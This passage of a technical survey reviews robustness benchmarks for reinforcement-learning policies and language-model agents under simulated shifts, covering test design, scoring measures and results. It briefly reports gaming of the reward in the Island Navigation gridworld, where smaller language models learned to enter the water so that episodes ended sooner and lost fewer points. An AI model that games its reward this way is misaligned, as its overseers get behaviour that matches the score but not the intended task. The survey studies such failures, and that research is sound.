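These three suites mostly test a policy that receives no further training. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for off-dynamics RL, where the agent also learns from a little target data. It has 80 locomotion tasks, 18 mazes and 24 tasks for a robot hand. Friction and gravity range from 0.1 to 5 times their source values, and other tasks restrict joints, resize limbs or rearrange the maze. A fixed target dataset contains only 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for a maze, because an agent with plenty of target data might not need the source at all. A good score on *ODRL* shows that a method adapts well, but it doesn't show that the policy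 would have coped without the target data.

### A Hopper test step by step

Chen and colleagues took the ranges for their combined Hopper test from OmniH2O, a 2024 system for controlling humanoid robots remotely. The table compares these ranges with the library's single-factor tests. Values with × are multiples of the normal value.

| Factor | Tested alone | Combined test |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | ×0.6 to ×1.4 | unchanged |
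| Body | shape, ×0.6 to ×1.4 | mass, ×0.81 to ×1.17 |
| Friction | not tested | ×0.38 to ×1.06 |
| Motor gear (torque per unit of action) | ×0.6 to ×1.4 | ×0.84 to ×1.14 |
| Push on the torso | 60 newtons for 12 steps, every 250 steps | 119 newtons for 10 steps, every 625 steps |
| Action noise (standard deviation) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Action delay | up to 1 step | 1 or 2 steps |

The combined test works as follows:

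1. Train five policies per method with different random seeds. By default, training uses the unaltered Hopper.
2. At the start of each test episode, draw the friction, mass, gear and delay. The first three draws are log-uniform, so halving a value is as likely as doubling it where the range allows both.
3. At each step, add noise to the policy's action, cut the result off at the motor's limits, and apply the delay.
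4. Push the torso when a push is due, in a random direction along the robot's path. An episode of 1,000 steps has one or two pushes.
5. Run 20 episodes per policy and average the returns.
6. Convert the average return R to a score of 100 × (R + 20.27)/(3,234.3 + 20.27). A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

Because of the chosen range, friction is below normal in 94% of episodes, so this is mainly a test on slippery floors. Bad combinations are rare. For example, only about one episode in 200 has friction below half its normal value, mass more than 10% above normal, gear more than 10% below normal and the longer delay. A run of 20 episodes therefore has only a 10% chance of including one. Training more policies doesn't raise that chance, because all policies use the same evaluation seed and therefore the same draws. The shared seed does make comparisons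 fairer, since no method gets easier episodes by luck.

### What the scores measure

Different measures can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose a tester tries both paths at the fork with slip probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11. The icy path is worth 8.8, 7, 5.2 and 3.4, and the dry path is always worth 6. The icy path has the higher average, 6.1, but the dry path has the higher minimum.

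| Measure | Icy path | Dry path |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return (slip 0.05) | 7 | 6 |
| Average over the grid | 6.1 | 6 |
| Worst case on the grid | 3.4 | 6 |
| Share of nominal return kept at 0.11 | 49% | 100% |
| Settings in which over 5% of trips end in a fall | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The nominal return contains no information about the shift, and Lyu and colleagues found that performance in the source does not reliably predict performance in the target. The average depends on which settings the tester includes. For example, adding a slip probability of 0.14 lowers the icy path's average to 5.2 and makes the dry path the better choice. An average predicts performance in deployment only if the settings appear in the grid about as often as they occur in reality.

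The reported worst case can be too high if the worst setting lies between grid points, or too low by chance. Suppose a policy's true average return is 3,000 at all 1,000 points of a grid, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. With five episodes per point, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be around 2,275. Running new episodes at the apparent worst point would correct this error.

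A bad policy can keep a large share of its return after a shift. A robot that always takes a third route, worth 1 both before and after the shift, keeps 100% of its return. The share also changes if a constant is added to every outcome, even though this changes no decision. Adding 50 raises the icy path's share from 49% to 94%.

Normalised scores depend on their reference points too. In *RobustRLlib*, a score of 100 stands for an expert's return on Hopper, the highest possible reward on a reaching task, and the return of the ordinary algorithm PPO on a pushing task, so an average over tasks mixes different standards. The reference points stay the same under every shift, so if weaker motors slow down even the best possible policy, the lower score reflects both the harder task and any fault in the tested policy. *ODRL* reduces this problem by providing reference returns for each of its tasks.

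RRLS scales scores so that the ordinary algorithm TD3 gets 0 and the robust algorithm M2TD3 gets 1. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, their worst-case returns differ by about 7,300 points, but M2TD3's results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 24,300. A method's score could therefore rise or fall by several units by chance.

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated humanoids with 416 muscles. Its robustness score is the area under the curve of success rate against disturbance strength. A controller that succeeds half the time at every strength gets the same score as one that starts at 100% and falls steadily to zero. The score can also be zero for reasons unrelated to robustness, as with one controller that fails to climb stairs even without a disturbance.

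A policy can get a high return while damaging the robot. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, and each episode has a limit of 20 on joint strain. One method opened the drawer in almost every episode but never stayed within the limit. Chen and colleagues report the share of episodes within the limit, which ignores the size of a violation. A policy with a strain of 21 in every episode scores 0%, while one with no strain in nine episodes out of ten and a strain of 150 in the tenth scores 90%, although the second may be more likely to break the arm.

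### Testing on the training shifts

A policy can score well without handling anything new if it was trained on the test conditions. For Hopper, *RobustRLlib*'s version of domain randomisation varies gravity, body shape and gear between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values during training. The mildest test level uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so only the other three levels test this method outside its training range.

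For the Unitree G1 humanoid, three of the five methods are trained on randomised physics and two on standard physics. Of the 31 test conditions, six lie inside the randomised ranges, 18 on their boundary and five outside, while the other two use unaltered physics. The comparison therefore partly measures which methods were trained under similar conditions.

RRLS provides the same uncertainty sets for training and evaluation. Like Iyengar's early experiments, this setup tests whether an algorithm solves the max-min problem for a given set, but doesn't measure how well its policies perform outside that set.

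### Missing combinations and arbitrary ranges

Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. Suppose frost alone raises the slip probability at the fork to 0.06, and so do worn wheels, but together they raise it to 0.12. The ice is worth 6.4 in each separate test, which is better than the dry path, but only 2.8 when both occur. Testing every combination soon requires far more settings. With six factors at five values each, changing one at a time takes 25 settings, while the full grid takes 15,625. Testing random combinations, as in the Hopper test, takes fewer runs but rarely includes the worst ones. A search can concentrate on settings where the policy does badly but may still miss the worst one.

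Some ranges are unrealistic. No robot on Earth will experience a 40% drop in gravity or the fivefold increase in *ODRL*. Such tests can still show how a policy reacts to unfamiliar dynamics, but a designer can't use them to estimate the chance of failure. Ranges taken from a real robot are better if the test robot is similar. The OmniH2O ranges come from work with humanoids, but Hopper has only one leg. Training delays also differ, lasting 20 to 60 milliseconds in the G1 test based on the same system, while Hopper's delays of one or two steps last 8 to 16 milliseconds.

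Measurements from the real robot give a firmer basis for simulated shifts. Chen and colleagues also tested a model that controls two robot arms from camera images. Hardware logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and a typical command error of 0.020 radians. Both correspond to the second of the four test levels, so the tests cover milder and harsher conditions than the robot's own.

### Tests that every policy fails

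A shift can be so severe that the scores no longer distinguish good methods from bad ones. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scaled the mass of every body part in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Their method averaged 66 on the standard version, but every method scored close to zero in the mass test, including one that only imitated the recorded actions. They concluded that the test was uninformative and did not count the result against any algorithm.

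AntMaze makes this problem worse because the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. A robot that falls just before the goal scores the same as one that falls at the start. Recording the distance covered would distinguish the two, and smaller changes in mass might show where each method begins to fail. A tester should also run the unaltered environment in the same software, because near-zero scores there would mean that the test is at fault rather than the extra mass.

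### Errors shared by source and target

Changing a simulator's settings can produce only shifts that the simulator can represent. If it models all bodies as perfectly rigid, for example, a policy that exploits this rigidity can keep its score in every altered version. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that *ODRL* mainly transfers policies from one simulation to another, and that several shifts may occur together in the real world. *RobustRLlib* adds tasks in a second simulator, Isaac Lab, but the policies tested there were also trained there.

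Training in one simulator and testing in another would reveal errors that differ between the two, but not simplifications they share.

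## What do simulated shifts reveal about policy failure?

Simulated shifts lower the scores of almost all policies, including robust ones. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions. Under the mildest shifts, such as 10% more or less gravity, the robust group scored 10.3 points higher on average, on a scale where 0 is usually a random policy's score and 100 an expert's. Under the strongest shifts, such as 40% more or less gravity, both groups scored lower and the gap was 5.1 points.

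At the fork, the dry path's lead over the ice grows instead, from 2 points at a slip probability of 0.10 to 8 at 0.20, because slippery ice cannot affect the dry path. A hopping robot cannot avoid a change in gravity in this way, since it has to use the same leg. The robust group's lead may also shrink because scores bunch near zero once most robots fall over.

### How much the robust methods add

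Part of the robust methods' lead as a group comes from the ordinary algorithms they build on, so Chen and colleagues also compared each of ten robust methods with the algorithm it extends.

| Type of robust method | Lead over the standard group | Gain over its own base algorithm | 95% interval for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
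| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The methods that generate futures scored 9.8 points higher than the standard group but only 2.5 points higher than IQL, the algorithm they all extend, so most of their lead comes from IQL. Online methods, which can train in a simulator, gained more than offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the datasets cover too few of the tested conditions. The intervals reflect differences between training seeds, so a different choice of tasks could change the results by more than the intervals indicate.

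The shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it performs best. In separate tests of each kind of shift, DR-SAC, a form of domain randomisation, performed best under changed dynamics, which it targets, but also under delays, which its training did not include. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an opponent that falsifies the policy's observations, performed best under altered actions as well as observation errors. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift.

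### Where the three test suites agree

In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues compared average-case and worst-case training on the same tasks. They trained five methods with ten seeds each and tested the policies on a grid of three physical parameters per robot. Each cell below gives the mean return over the grid, followed by the return at the grid's worst point.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
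|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (standard) | 2,600 / −124 | 2,351 / −546 | 733 / 69 | 2,965 / 114 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 / 20 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 1,688 / 245 | 4,611 / 1,318 |
| M2TD3 (worst parameters) | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
| RARL | 4,651 / 960 | 207 / −212 | 276 / 170 | 2,493 / 360 |
| NR-MDP (altered actions) | 4,198 / −745 | 1,389 / −819 | 340 / 6 | 1,501 / 16 |

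The benefit of the worst-case objective is clearest on Ant. Domain randomisation had the highest average there but earned almost nothing at its worst setting. M2TD3's average was about a quarter lower, but it earned 2,323 at its worst setting. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did better than M2TD3 on average and about equally well in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that worst-case training adds little there because the cheetah stays balanced when its mass or friction changes.

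Robust training can also make a policy worse. RARL beat TD3 at the worst point on all four robots but had a lower average on three of them. NR-MDP, the action-based method from Tessler and colleagues, did worse than TD3 at the worst point on every robot. This result fits the earlier argument that an opponent that can only alter actions may not prepare a policy for different physics.

No method did well at the worst Hopper settings, where the best score was 274, while an expert scores about 3,234 with normal physics. Some of these settings may be too hard for any policy.

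Gu and colleagues found similar limits with *Robust Gymnasium*. Noise in observations or actions lowered the score of PPO, a standard algorithm, faster when it had trained without noise. Compared with a stable environment, OMPO, a robust method, did much worse when gravity and wind varied on Ant or when Hopper's torso and foot changed length. But gravity on Ant ranged from normal to about double, so part of the drop there probably comes from the task being harder.

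OMPO kept learning during these changes, unlike the policies in the RRLS and main *RobustRLlib* tests. Controlled evidence is scarcer for agents that keep learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no earlier study that had changed each of the five problem components in its taxonomy in the same environment while the agent kept interacting with it.

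In all three suites, robust methods still lose much of their score under some shifts. In RRLS and *RobustRLlib*, the best method also depends on the task. These results support testing several methods on the intended task rather than choosing one by its average rank.

### When shifts combine

Chen and colleagues ran two tests that combined several shifts, one on Hopper and one on Pusher, a robot arm that moves an object to a target. They used the strongest online method overall, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL. Dynamics shifts lowered scores the most on both tasks. The next largest drop came from delay on Hopper, which lowered the score by about two-thirds, and from a moved goal on Pusher, which lowered it by about a quarter. With all the shifts together, both methods scored less than half of what they had in the unaltered environment.

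This ranking depends on how the testers built the shifts. The dynamics shifts covered four physical factors on each task, while delay was a single factor. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's parts ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, whereas Peng and colleagues used a range of a quarter to four times normal when training for a real arm. The results show that these combinations make these policies fail, but not that dynamics will be the main problem on a given real robot.

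DR-SAC might have performed better under that combination, because it had led in the separate tests of dynamics and delay, the two most damaging shifts on Hopper. Some of ATLA-SA-PPO's overall strength may come from longer training, since it trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO and one million for DR-SAC.

### Reliance on exact timing and contact

A policy can depend on details of the source environment that the designer never intended to matter. On Hopper, a delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds cut the score by two-thirds. With that delay, a correction that would have kept the robot upright in the source environment arrives after its body has moved.

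Peng and colleagues' robot arm depended similarly on timing. Its success rate fell to 29% when it was trained with a fixed time between actions. This weakness is at least easy to test for by adding a delay to the simulator.

Contact is harder to simulate. Lee's hammering example comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand, in which a policy trained only by trial and error held the hammer awkwardly, while one that also learned from human demonstrations held it more naturally. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a strange technique in simulation, but it doesn't show that the awkward grip would fail with a real hammer.

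### Small errors that grow

A shift that does little harm at each step can still cause a failure later. Suppose an unexpected load pushes a robot 1 millimetre off course at every step. If the policy corrects 5% of the existing error each time, the error levels off at 20 millimetres. If the existing error instead grows by 5% per step, as it might for a pole that has begun to tip, it reaches about 2.6 metres after 100 steps.

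Long before that, the robot reaches states it never encountered in training, where its neural networks may give poor outputs, which can push it further off course.

Herremans and colleagues' planner provides indirect evidence for this second stage. On the Reacher arm, the planner did worse than the original policy unless it stopped simulating when its models disagreed. The test measured errors in the agent's own predictions rather than drift on a real robot, but it shows that a network can mislead an agent in unfamiliar states.

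### Falling instead of slowing down

Some shifts reduce performance gradually until the robot loses its balance, after which it earns no more reward. Chen and colleagues say that delay reduces performance so much on Hopper because a robot that reacts late falls over rather than hopping more slowly.

Policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid showed the same weakness. When actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

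An average return can hide these falls. Suppose a Hopper policy earns 3,000 in an episode without a fall and 300 if it falls early. An average of 1,650 means that half the episodes ended in an early fall. Another policy could have the same average by hopping slowly and never falling. A designer who wants to protect the robot would prefer the slower policy, so testers should report the share of episodes that end in a fall as well as the average return.

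### High returns with broken safety limits

A policy can also damage the robot while completing its task. Chen and colleagues ran their drawer task, which limits joint strain, under 14 conditions outside the reference training ranges, including different handle friction and delays of up to 67 milliseconds.

DR-PPO, which uses domain randomisation, and SPiDR-PPO each opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. DR-PPO never stayed within the limit, while SPiDR-PPO did so in 84% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO treats the limit as a constraint during training and adds a penalty where its randomised simulators predict different next states.

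The result, from three training seeds, shows that a policy can earn a high return and still behave unsafely. The shifts may not have caused the violations, though. DR-PPO's training objective does not include the limit, so the policy may well break it under normal physics too. Testers can check this by reporting the same safety measure in the unaltered environment.

### The shifted lava task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included small tests of such failures before the current suites existed. In one task, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The safe crossing stays in the same place throughout training, but the edges of the lava are moved by one cell in the test.

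If the state is only the agent's position, this is a kernel shift, because a step that used to be safe now leads into lava. The agent can solve the task either by looking at the new layout and changing its route, or by learning a route that stays well away from the lava, like the robot that takes the dry path.

Leike and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this and other tasks. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they struggled to reach the highest return on the robustness tasks.

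Almost nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on these grids. Without training, the models scored far below zero on the shifted lava task. After reinforcement learning, models of several sizes succeeded, and their validation scores closely followed their training scores. Models can therefore learn to handle this kind of shift, but these results do not show that they could handle a different kind.

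In Island Navigation, another task in the same set, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the surrounding water. Smaller models learned to head for the water because this ended the episode sooner and so lost fewer points than wandering. One training run of a larger model came close to the highest possible score, but other runs of the same model did not. These failures did not require a change in the environment, so a poor score in an altered environment does not by itself prove that the alteration caused it.

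### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary tests can miss dangerous failures. If a policy fails in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random episodes has a 90% chance of finding no failure.

If the tester knows that all the failures start from the same 1% of situations, a better test is possible:

1. Draw half of the 1,000 episodes from those situations. The policy fails there 1% of the time, so the test finds about five failures.
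2. Correct for the choice. The test draws these situations 50 times as often as they occur, so each failure counts as only 1/50.
3. Divide by the number of episodes. The estimate is (5/50)/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate.

The tester usually does not know which situations will make an agent fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposed learning this from related agents that are less robust and therefore fail more often. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, its method took minutes to hours to find catastrophic failures and estimate how often they occur, while ordinary testing took days.

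A failure found this way proves that the policy can fail in the simulator. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the final policy may fail in ways that weaker versions of it do not. The estimated failure rate applies to the real world only if dangerous situations are as common there as in the simulator.

### Robots that use vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Chen and colleagues adapted one such model, π0.5, to a task in which two robot arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. They then varied eight factors in a simulator.

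The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The size of the change to the image did not explain this drop, since a change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much as the blur but had almost no effect on performance.

Blur is an observation shift, so a designer who prepared this model only for different physics would miss its greatest weakness in these tests.

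The score measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. A robot could make nearly the right movements and still drop the battery. Motor controllers that hold the arms in their commanded positions could also hide some of gravity's effect. The test shows a large difference between the effects of blur and gravity for one model on one task, but it only suggests that physical shifts matter less for such models in real use.

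### Language-model agents in altered software

Agents that use a computer also face kernel shifts, because the same command can give a different result after a software update or a change in permissions. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ToolQA-D, in which the names and behaviour of software tools change over time without notice to the agent.

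Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured the effect on agents that work through a command line. They built each test from a successful attempt:

1. Find something the attempt relied on that the instructions do not mention, such as permission to write to a folder.
2. Change the environment so that this no longer holds, but keep the instructions and the success criterion.
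3. Check that the old solution now fails and that an adapted one works.
4. Keep the test only if GPT-5.5, the model used to build it, can solve it at least once.

The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Original | Altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
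| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

The average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on one harder set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. As with the robots, a good score in the original environment did not reliably predict a good score in the altered one. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the altered ones.

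The agents often noticed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 78.5% of all attempts and revised its plan in 77.5%. For Grok-4.20, these figures were only 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed. When the instructions described the change in advance, the agents recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average.

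These tests run real software, so they avoid the simplified physics that limits robot simulators. But they include only changes chosen to defeat a known solution, so they measure how well an agent recovers when something it relied on changes, not how often such changes occur in real work. GPT-5.5 may also have an advantage, because the researchers kept only tasks it could solve. Singh and colleagues add that the results do not show how agents cope with several changes at once or with very long tasks.

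Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks did not close the gap. It raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) likewise warns that agents fine-tuned on example solutions tend to overfit to the sequences of steps in those examples.

Singh and colleagues then replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, much as domain randomisation varies a simulator. The success rate on new altered tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, depending on how they chose the tasks, and changed little on the original ones. Training the model to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised the rate on new altered tasks further, to 37.9%. That was still 26 points below the same model's 64.3% on the original tasks.
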